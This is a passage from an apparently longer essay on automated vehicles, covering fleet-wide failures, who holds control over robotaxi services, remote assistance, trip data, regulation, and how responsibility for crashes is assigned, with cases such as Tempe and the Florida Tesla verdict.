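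Waymo's cars caused another blockage in San Francisco in July 2026, when some of them sat in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that they blocked the road for hours. Most human drivers stuck in traffic would turn off to find a charger or a petrol station before running out.

A fault shared by many cars can also be dangerous before anyone knows about it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. As Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts, the taxi dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the software did it with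 a person under the car. The next month, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, any of which might have done the same.

These failures don't cancel out the safety gains. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, and its injury rate is still far below that of human drivers. But the figures don't include harm to patients whose ambulances can't get through. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should make companies prove they could handle an earthquake, when blocked streets could lead to far more deaths.

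A city could reduce the danger by having several companies with different software, so that one fault wouldn't stop every taxi, but the city would then have to get each new traffic rule into several systems. A company could also try each update on a few cars before installing it in the rest. That would limit the harm from a bad update, but if the update contained a new speed limit for a school, most of the fleet would keep passing the school at the old speed until the trial ended.

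## Local control, global control and who holds each

A company that can send a new speed limit to every car in its fleet has a power that no driver ever had, so some of its control is new rather than taken from drivers.

The terms "local control" and "global control" are Di Nucci's, from the title of a chapter in *The Control Paradox* on smartphones, empowerment and surveillance. For driving, one can define them independently of his account by writing the result of a journey as

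$$r = f(c, s),$$

where $c$ stands for the passenger's choices, such as an address, and $s$ for the settings of the service, such as its area, fares and software. The passenger has local control to the extent that changing $c$ changes the result as she intends while $s$ stays the same. Someone has global control to the extent that they can change $s$, and with it the results open to everyone who uses the service.

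One person's local control can therefore grow along with another's global control. Suppose the woman from Los Angeles makes 50 trips a year and would arrive on time for 45 of them in her own car, or 49 in a driverless taxi. (The figures are invented.) If there is also a 5% chance that the company will leave her district before the year begins, she can still expect between 46 and 47 on-time trips by taxi, more than with her own car. But that average treats the company's departure like any other cause of missed trips, such as a flat tyre, and leaves out the fact that somebody else decides whether she can travel.

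Drivers are subject to global control too. The state can suspend a driver's licence, and a council can close a street. But before cars were automated, a carmaker could not stop one by changing a map.

### What the company decides

The company sets the service area, fares and hours, and writes the software. It could double its fares at five o'clock and so keep poorer passengers out of its cars at rush hour without refusing any of them a ride.

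A company that runs automated taxis can also refuse one person every car it has. A taxi driver who dislikes a passenger can leave her at the kerb, but another driver may stop a minute later. If an employee of the company wrongly blamed her for a mess that the previous passenger left, and the company closed her account, she would lose all her future trips with it because of one mistake about one ride.

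The people who gain the most local control may be the most exposed to the company's power to withdraw service. If the company bars a blind rider or leaves her area, she can't drive herself instead, as a sighted rider with a car could.

### What remote workers can and cannot do

Each company also employs people who can affect a trip from far away. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. They answer requests from the software, usually within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for the next one. They don't watch the cars continuously.

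After Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, his office published letters in which Waymo and Tesla described what their workers may do (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for help | The car | The car or a passenger |
| Choosing a path | Workers suggest one, and the car may refuse | Workers may change the car's path or destination |
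| Moving the car | Workers may prompt a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to leave a fast road | As a last resort, workers may drive it at up to 10 miles an hour |
| Other powers | Checking whether the car is occupied or dirty; dealing with riders and police after a crash | Locking or unlocking doors, restarting the system, talking to riders |

Waymo said that its workers had used the 2-mile-an-hour tool only in training. Neither company relies on remote staff to avoid a collision, because the signal delay is too long. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo and an agent in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the agent is in the Philippines, where about half of them work. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels 2 metres in the first case and more than 3 in the second, not counting the agent's reaction time.

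Tesla's workers have more power over a passenger. They can change her destination and lock or unlock her doors. Tesla doesn't mention her consent as a condition, though she may well have asked for the change. Tesla says that workers can't connect to cars at will, that it logs everything they do remotely, and that it audits some sessions each week. These safeguards make misuse less likely, but Tesla runs them itself.

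Companies and critics disagree about whether people who help automated cars remotely are driving them. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) proposes distinguishing remote driving from remote assistance by the stage at which the car's software processes the worker's input, rather than by the worker's actions or workstation. By this definition, someone in an office could turn a steering wheel and still only be assisting, if the software treated the turn as one input among others when planning the car's path.

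A remote agent's answer can determine whether an automated car proceeds, as a case in Austin, Texas, shows. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

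*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists several kinds of remote help, including changing what the car perceives and suggesting a path. The Austin agent changed what the car perceived. Waymo designed its cars to refuse unsafe paths, but a car has less basis for rejecting an agent's answer about what is in front of it, because it requests that help only when its own perception is uncertain. In Michon's terms, the agent effectively made the tactical decision to go, while the car kept operational control.

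The engineer Philip Koopman makes a similar point more bluntly in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He holds that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. "Driver" is a strong word for someone who answers one question and moves on, but Koopman is right that the car's safety record alone doesn't show which decisions the software made and which a person made.

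The public can't easily find out how often remote workers intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose the figure. Waymo told Markey that the number of requests is a poor guide because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent replies. It could have avoided that problem by publishing the number of replies its cars used. Hubbard's count of stalled cars in California is a partial substitute, but a car can ask for help without stalling.

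Markey's staff also criticise Waymo for using overseas agents who have no American driving licence, and they question whether the agent in the school bus case had one. The NTSB placed that agent in Michigan, so the case is weak evidence against overseas staff, and it suggests that domestic staff can get a simple question wrong. Markey's office has announced plans for a law on remote workers' locations, qualifications and delays, and on what companies must report about them.

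Remote workers can also do things a driver in the car would have done. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### What trip records reveal

A driverless taxi company has to know where its passengers are going, and it can keep a record of their trips. A year of one woman's trips might reveal a pregnancy, a religion or an affair. If she drove herself in an old car, no taxi company would have that record, although her phone might leave one elsewhere.

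Tesla told Markey that it encrypts vehicle data or removes identifying details, and that the data stays inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user's consent or a legal requirement. Whoever holds the encryption key can still read the data, and removing names may not protect people much. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone-location records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Two taxi rides supply that many. Taxi records cover less of a person's life than phone records do, so the percentage may not apply to them. Singling out a set of trips also isn't the same as naming the traveller, though a pick-up outside the same house every morning gives a strong hint.

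Bloomberg's Julia Love reported in 2023 that police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had obtained search warrants for video from Waymo's cars. Such video can help solve a hit-and-run, but it also shows pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to Waymo's terms, so they have even less say over it than passengers do.

Yet the public needs some of this data to control the companies. After the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, investigators learned from the car's data that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 37 minutes. They could also establish that the car had not detected the truck, but not why, according to the sociologist Jack Stilgoe's article *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. Stilgoe wants laws that make companies share crash data, so that investigators don't have to depend on goodwill. Such a law wouldn't have to expose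 everyone's journeys, because investigators need to know what the car detected before a crash but seldom need records of earlier trips.

### What police and regulators can do

An officer at a fire can wave a human driver back, and the driver will usually understand. A driverless car needs another way to receive the order. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, companies must give emergency workers a phone line and a way to talk to a remote operator through the car. Emergency officials can mark out an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. If a car breaks a traffic rule, police can send the company a notice, since there is no driver to ticket.

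Electronic closures could save lives in a wildfire. They also let one official redirect hundreds of cars at once, whereas police at a roadblock must turn drivers away one by one. If officials misused this power to isolate a protest, people who depend on driverless taxis could be unable to get there or leave. Keeping a record of each closure and letting a court review it are reasonable safeguards even if nobody expects such abuse.

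Other rules followed complaints. After robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas planned to require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards with a similar aim.

A regulator can also stop a whole fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of Cruise's taxis dragged a pedestrian. The suspension ended the company's driverless rides in the state, even for passengers who were happy with them.

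Regulators usually move more slowly. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), prompted by a media report of a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta that September. In December, Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling the software of 3,067 cars. The Austin incident followed a month later. In November 2026, more than a year after the Atlanta incident, the agency was still investigating whether the fix had worked, because reports of similar incidents had continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

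The regulator may also act only after cars are on the road. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and need an exemption for those that don't. Bode (2026) reports in *robotaxis* that Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption, while the regulator began investigating Tesla over Cybercabs already operating in Austin.

### Who the law puts in charge

Traffic law long assumed that each car had a driver who could control it. Lawmakers have replaced that assumption in different ways.

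| Rule | Who has authority | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) | A driver, who must be able to control the vehicle at all times | In force in member countries, which don't include the United States |
| Amendment to the convention, Article 34 bis | An automated system can take the driver's place if it meets a country's own rules | In force since July 2022 |
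| German autonomous driving law (2021) | A human "technical supervisor", who can switch off the system and approve manoeuvres; state authorities approve operating areas | In force |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (UK) | A company that answers for how the car drives, and a licensed operator when nobody aboard has to take charge | Partly in force; the government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |
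| Global UN regulation on automated driving | Manufacturers, who must show that their systems are safe | Approved in June 2026; countries must still apply it through their own law |
| California's rules | State agencies, which license the cars and the passenger services | In force, with the new emergency powers since July 2026 |

The convention's amendment lets an automated system count as the driver, but leaves each country to decide which systems qualify and who may run them. An older UN regulation, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver stands ready, and requires that the driver be able to override the system. Most of these rules do not give that power to a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi.

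Germany comes closest to keeping a human in the driver's old role. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* explains that the technical supervisor must ensure that the car complies with traffic law, but doesn't have to monitor it permanently. German law also requires the car to refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre if it would endanger people. This division of authority resembles Waymo's, but the legislature imposed it, so a company can't choose to drop it. The German rules might not have prevented the Austin error, since a supervisor can misjudge a school bus as easily as an agent can.

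The British law gives local government more say than California does. A company that wants to run something like a taxi service under the Act's permit scheme needs the consent of the local licensing authority, so in London, Transport for London could refuse a service before it starts. In California, state agencies license driverless taxis and cities have no veto, so San Francisco has to persuade someone else to restrict a service that is already running. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the city seeking federal help after traffic jams and the power outage.

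### Power that people cannot contest

Philip Pettit, whose distinction between active and virtual control applies to Frankfurt's driver, is also a leading defender of the republican theory of freedom. On this theory, a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her choices as they please, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants, but who still has to keep his master happy. Defenders of the theory call this domination. A law can interfere with people without dominating them if they can contest it on equal terms and get it changed.

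Under this theory, whether the company dominates a woman who has sold her car depends on what she could do if it stopped serving her, even if it never does. The count of successful trips didn't measure that.

If the company wrongly bars her over the mess in the cab, she can write to it and hope it changes its mind. Anti-discrimination law would help her if the company had barred her because of her race or disability, but probably not if it had blamed her for another passenger's mess. If California suspends her driving licence, she can ask for a hearing and then go to court. She therefore has a better way to challenge the state than the company, even though the state may treat her worse.

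A passenger has little recourse if a driverless taxi company leaves her district. American transit agencies that take federal money for city services must seek public comment before they raise fares or make major cuts. A taxi company generally has no such duty when it changes its service area. It would be fair to give passengers the same right to comment on driverless taxis once many of them depend on the service, though a company that couldn't leave an unprofitable area might never enter it.

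People can contest a decision without being able to reverse it alone. One parent in Austin couldn't make Waymo change its software, just as one voter can't lower a speed limit. But the Austin school district reported the cars to the authorities, two federal agencies investigated, and Waymo issued a recall. By the republican test, the children and their parents had some protection from Waymo's power, though it was slow and may not have fully worked. A passenger whose account is wrongly closed has less protection, because few public bodies take up a complaint about one person's rides.

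### Public rules or competition

Stilgoe thinks governments should lead. His *Seeing Like a Tesla* (2017) argues that so-called autonomous cars depend on mapped, connected and well-marked roads, so cities will face pressure to rebuild their streets for them. He recalls a Volvo executive whose prototype lost its way in Los Angeles in 2015 with the city's mayor aboard. The executive complained light-heartedly that the city needed to paint its roads, presenting the car's failure as a problem for the public to fix.

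Stilgoe, drawing on the historian Peter Norton's work, describes a similar change in the 1920s, when the American car industry helped persuade cities to reorganise their streets around cars. People who had walked where they liked became "jaywalkers". Drivers gained a great deal of local control over their journeys, but pedestrians, few of whom had agreed to the change, lost control over the street.

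Stilgoe therefore rejects the argument that a lower death toll settles the matter. In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, he argues that technologies spread risks and benefits unevenly, and that people have a legitimate interest in how a complex system works as well as in its average results. He supports a proposal to test automated cars before release and monitor them afterwards, much as regulators do with medicines. He wrote in 2018, when American governments required little of the companies. California's permits and the school bus recall have since partly achieved what he wanted, but they mostly came after failures showed they were needed.

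Government control may not serve the public either. In *Let us take over!*, a review of Stilgoe's 2020 book on the same theme, Bornschlegl objects that politicians may deliberately leave a technology unregulated to suit private interests. He adds that when officials invite citizens to take part in decisions, the results tend to confirm what the experts already thought. If he is right, a public hearing on driverless taxis could give residents the appearance of global control while the company and the officials kept the actual control.

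People who prefer markets can also make a republican argument. The political theorist Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), defends competition as a protection against domination, because people who can easily leave don't have to please anyone. If one company raises its fares, a passenger with three taxi apps can switch in a minute without needing a hearing, while the school bus investigation has taken more than a year. Competition also protects people with unusual needs whom a majority might ignore, if some company finds it worthwhile to serve them.

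But this protects only customers, and only where there are several services. A cyclist can't choose which company's cars drive on her street. A wheelchair user gains nothing from having three apps if none of their driverless cars has a ramp. Companies can also share information about people they have barred, as Uber and Lyft have done since 2021 with drivers removed for serious assaults. They had good reason to, but if companies shared a similar list of passengers, someone barred by one company's mistake would be barred by all of them.

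Owning a car can protect a woman from being refused a ride, but a maker that controls the car's software can take away much of that security. In 2020 Tesla remotely removed driver-assistance features from a used Model S after its new owner had bought it from a dealer, and restored them after press coverage. Under its plan for unsupervised driving, Tesla would also decide where a privately owned car may drive itself.

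Owners would have more control if they could keep an old version of the software, take the car to an independent mechanic and decide who sees their trip records. Carmakers reasonably object to the first, because an owner who could refuse any update could refuse the one that makes her car stop for school buses. Someone would need the power to overrule her to protect the children.

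## Responsibility when no one is driving

After a crash, people usually consider first whether the driver was at fault, but a driverless taxi has no driver. If the owner of a self-driving car refused an update that made it stop for school buses, and the car then drove past one, she would be easy to blame. It is harder to say who is responsible if she installed every update, the engineers tested the software carefully, and the car still hit a child.

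### How a responsibility gap could arise

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from Fischer and Ravizza's principle that people are responsible only for what they control. He adds that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among suitable alternatives.

The principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. The maker in effect passes control to the user by explaining in the operating instructions how the machine will behave.

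Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. To have that control, she must be able to predict what the machine will do, or supervise it and step in.
3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so its makers can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
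4. Its users often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
5. So neither the makers nor the users are responsible for some of the things it does.

If it still seems that someone should answer for the harm, there is a responsibility gap. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, and the passengers had no way to prevent it.

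Driverless cars fit the third step less well than the lift does. Companies such as Waymo release their software in versions, so engineers can test a version before it drives the cars. But testing can't cover every situation on the road, and engineers can't tell just by inspecting a trained neural network how it will respond to a new situation.

The second step is more doubtful. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that a person who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random can be responsible for the harm it does, even though she can't predict or control that harm. Her control over whether to use the device may be enough to make her responsible.

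### Responsibility for a manoeuvre and for the service

Local responsibility is responsibility for a particular manoeuvre, such as failing to brake for a cyclist. Global responsibility is responsibility for putting the system on the road and keeping it there. Matthias makes a similar distinction in a note, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling that type of lift without proper warnings, even if it isn't responsible for the executive's wait. He sets this aside as a different point, but for driverless cars global responsibility may matter more than local responsibility.

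Waymo reports a rate of about 7 injury crashes per 10 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had about 38 over the same distance. The company can't predict where the next crash will happen, but it can estimate how many there will be, and it decides whether to drive those miles. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. He is right about local responsibility, but global responsibility concerns the decision to drive, and the company needs these statistics to defend that decision.

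The defence would fail if engineers found that three of the seven crashes came from a fault they could fix in a week, and their managers delayed the repair to save money. Those managers would be to blame for the crashes that followed, even though none of them controlled the brakes. A regulator that knew about the fault and let the cars keep running would also have global responsibility. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio make a similar argument about the political leader who might be responsible for drones she can no longer switch off.

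### The drunk driver's earlier choice

Philosophers have an older explanation of how someone can be responsible for an event that she couldn't prevent when it happened. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe a man called Dan who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. By then he can't help it, but he could have stayed sober. His responsibility for the crash is derivative, which means that it comes from his responsibility for something he did earlier. (The tracing condition of meaningful human control is different, because someone can meet it without having made a blameworthy choice.)

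Dan has derivative responsibility only if he had control when he made the earlier choice and could foresee what it might lead to. Both are true of him, since everyone knows that drinking makes driving dangerous. They may also be true of a driver who turns on a supervised system and starts reading her email. She may be unable to react in time when a lorry pulls out, but she chose to stop watching the road.

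Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that people often could not have foreseen the later harm when they made the earlier choice. His best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 deliberately makes himself rude because he thinks girls like it. Years later, still rude and now a manager, he has to tell a group of employees they are being laid off, and he does it cruelly without noticing. Vargas expects us to blame Jeff, but he supposes that by now Jeff can't help being cruel, and that no 15-year-old could have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise what people have to know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

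Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has really lost control of his behaviour. Even if he has, they say, to be responsible he only had to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. Similarly, a drunk driver can be responsible without knowing in advance which pedestrian he will hit.

Their reply works for some crashes of automated cars. Cruise's engineers may not have foreseen that one of their taxis would drag a pedestrian along the road, but they could have foreseen that a car might make a collision worse by moving afterwards, and that may be specific enough. Every company can foresee something as broad as "one of our cars will hurt someone", even if its cars are far safer than human drivers. Dan's earlier choice was wrong because he had no good reason to expose other people to the danger, whereas putting a safer car on the road may have been right, and if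 so, a foreseeable crash doesn't make anyone blameworthy.

Vargas's objection is harder to answer when a driver comes to trust a supervised system gradually. Many of the Tesla drivers whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said they had relaxed little by little as they gained experience. Like Jeff, such a driver has acquired a bad habit without deciding to become dangerous, and she may never have chosen to stop paying attention. Fischer and Tognazzini could say that she should have expected a long run of easy trips to dull her attention, but this effect is much less widely known than that of alcohol. The carmaker is more likely to know about this effect because it can study thousands of drivers.

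### Cars that act under human direction

Nyholm thinks that many worries about responsibility gaps arise because people imagine automated cars acting on their own. He accepts that a car can be a limited kind of agent, since it pursues a destination, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But people set the destination and the rules, and they can stop the car or change its software. The car also can't discuss the reasons for what it does or take criticism, as a responsible adult can. Nyholm compares the car with a small child who rakes leaves because a parent has asked her to, while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but they do it together, under the parent's authority.

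To show what follows for blame, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult planned it and would give new orders if necessary. Nyholm thinks that when an automated car crashes, we should likewise ask which of the people directing it is most responsible, instead of whether anyone is.

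Companies have given different answers about who is responsible when an automated car crashes. On February 14, 2016, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and the company admitted that it bore "some responsibility". After the fatal Tesla crash that May, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars. Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense, because Tesla's driver was supposed to supervise the car, while Google's own staff monitored and updated Google's test cars.

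He suggests some questions to ask in harder cases. The answers below are for a private car with supervised automation and for a driverless taxi.

| Nyholm's question | Supervised private car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the car? | The driver | The company |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver | The passenger can start and end the ride; the company can withdraw the car |
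| Whose preferences does its driving style follow? | Mostly the maker's | The company's |
| Who can best observe how it drives? | The driver on this trip, the maker across all its cars | The company |
| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | The maker, and perhaps the driver | The company |

For the taxi, the answer is nearly always the company. For the supervised car, it is sometimes the driver and sometimes the maker. Nyholm doesn't say how to weigh these answers, which he calls a very difficult question. He adds that people can be responsible for things they don't directly control because of what they own or the roles they hold.

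Blame is easier to assign in the bank robbery than in a crash, because the adult wants the robbery to happen, whereas nobody at a taxi company wants the car to hit a cyclist. If the engineers, managers and regulators all did their jobs well and the cyclist died anyway, answering Nyholm's questions would identify the people in charge but wouldn't show that any of them did wrong. In an example from Matthias, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Some supposed responsibility gaps may be accidents of this kind.

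### Whether users have a duty to step in

A government could try to close the gap by making the person in the car responsible for watching the road and intervening. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, think this is legitimate as long as it saves lives. Suppose that automation cut deaths by 15% and an attentive driver cut the remaining deaths by another 15%. Of every 100 people who would have died without automation, about 72 would die, compared with 85 if nobody watched. That would be a good reason to make people watch, at least when they could see the danger coming and react in time.

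But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that people could do this once cars drove as safely as the average person. They cite German statistics in which cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres, and suppose that an automated car might have one every 2 million. Someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would then have an accident to prevent once every 133 years, on average. She might also cause accidents by taking over when the car was driving correctly.

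Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically can't intervene in time, it is a kind of defamation for the state to blame them for failing to. When the state convicts someone, it tells the public that her inattention killed a person. If she never had a real chance to prevent the death, that claim is false, and she has a right that the state not make it. They therefore regard a duty to intervene as a temporary measure for the early years of automated driving. They also point out that this duty would keep blind people and some elderly people from using the cars.

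The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh raised a related worry in 2016. He held that responsibility depends on what people know as well as what they do, and that people are responsible *to* others, such as those they meet on the road. A driver has to keep noticing those people. The user of a self-driving car becomes less engaged with the road, and may see a pedestrian as little more than part of the scenery. She may then be less able to act responsibly and less aware of the people she is responsible to.

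Coeckelbergh's worry fits the evidence that supervising drivers lose track of the traffic around them. It is a weaker objection to driverless taxis, because a passenger's attention doesn't protect pedestrians. A bus passenger isn't morally at fault for reading while the bus goes past a school. The worry still applies to a taxi passenger's choices as a customer and a citizen. If she never looks up, she won't notice that the taxi frightens cyclists, and she will have no reason to complain.

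### Sharing the cost of a joint risk

Even if users have no duty to intervene, they might have to pay for crashes because they chose to travel in a way that could hurt someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin compare making all users of automated cars share the cost of every crash with making each user pay for the crashes of the car she was using. In an invented example, a million users' cars cause 20 crashes a year, each costing $500,000. Under the shared scheme, each user pays $10 a year. Under the individual scheme, 20 users owe $500,000 each and the rest owe nothing.

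Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to share the cost, because the 20 users did nothing that the others didn't do, and blaming them for the crashes would mean blaming them for bad luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that luck sometimes affects blame, but only when the driver did something wrong. In his view, a speeding driver who kills a child is much more to blame than one who drives just as fast on an empty street. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, since every car trip puts other people at some risk. So if Nagel were right, even the most careful driver would become gravely guilty if they hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car, and Nagel himself doesn't accept that.

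They suggest a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. A driverless taxi company can do much the same by buying insurance and including the premium in its fares. The woman on her way to the dentist would then pay her share of the cost without anyone accusing her of wrongdoing.

This scheme is weak because users can't make the software safer, and if they paid for every crash, the company would save nothing by preventing one. For this reason, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want manufacturers to keep some liability, especially if they knowingly sell a car with a serious defect because it would be too expensive to fix. But they also think the state should limit manufacturers' liability if it would otherwise stop the development of cars that save lives. That concern was reasonable in 2014, but companies have since put thousands of driverless cars on American roads without any general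 protection from lawsuits, so it is a weaker reason for limiting liability now.

Insurance also can't satisfy everyone who wants justice. Nyholm describes John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm, but the robot isn't fit for punishment and no human is fully responsible for what it did. A bereaved family may get its money within a month and still want someone punished. That creates pressure to find someone, even if no one deserves it, and the most visible candidate is often whoever was sitting in the car.

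### The operator in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human closest to an automated system, who takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include plant operators and airline pilots whose automated systems left them to deal with a failure they had trouble understanding.

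The prosecution after the Tempe crash looks like an example. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had criticised both the operator and the company, but only the operator faced criminal charges.

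But she doesn't completely fit Elish's description. Her job was to watch the road, and doing it would probably have made a difference. Convicting her was therefore not defamation in Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's sense, since she had a real chance to do her duty. Her responsibility was also partly derivative, because she had looked at her phone throughout the trip. The way the authorities divided the blame does support Elish. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and supervised its operators poorly. These choices applied to every test car it ran, yet nobody at the company faced charges for them. Uber bore a financial cost, however, because it settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

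### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A jury in Miami divided responsibility differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

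Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's careless driving did not settle whether Tesla was also to blame, especially since he had testified that he thought the system would prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025). She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had warned drivers properly, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual that owners read on the car's touchscreen.

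Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the crash happened on a two-lane surface street, where drivers could turn on Autopilot even though Tesla had not designed it for that kind of road. The victims' side argued that the car should have had software that stopped Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

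In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes a serious argument for Tesla, saying that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. If so, he had more control over the car's speed than most people who use Autopilot, and he was largely responsible for that drive. But two of the three missing features concern whether Autopilot should have been available to him on that road and in that state of attention, which Tesla had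 decided for every Model S it sold. The jury could therefore blame McGee for the drive and Tesla for the design without contradicting itself.

The punitive damages are harder to defend on the same evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also sides with Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a jury that found the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for punishing Tesla so heavily. A smaller share of the fault can still be serious fault, as when a garage knowingly returns a car with bad brakes to a man who then drives it drunk. But according to Tesla, Florida law requires "reckless disregard for human life" for punitive damages, so the victims' side would have to show more than a defective design.

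Judge Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September the victims' side told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

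The jury divided the fault into shares that had to add up to 100%, so Tesla's 33% doesn't measure how much control it had, even if the verdict survives. The shares could have been the same if McGee and Tesla had each had half as much control over what happened.

### Who pays in Britain and Germany

British and German law make sure that a victim can claim money without first working out who was in control.

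| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | The car's insurer, if the car was driving itself | The car's keeper, normally through compulsory insurance |
| Whether the victim has to prove fault | No | No |
| Who may have to pay in the end | Anyone else who is legally liable, such as the manufacturer | The manufacturer of a defective car, or a driver or supervisor who was at fault |

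The British rule comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and covers only vehicles the government recognises as able to drive themselves. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money. It can also limit what it owes an owner who altered the software, or who failed to install an update she knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. So an owner who refuses the school bus update could have to pay for the crash herself.

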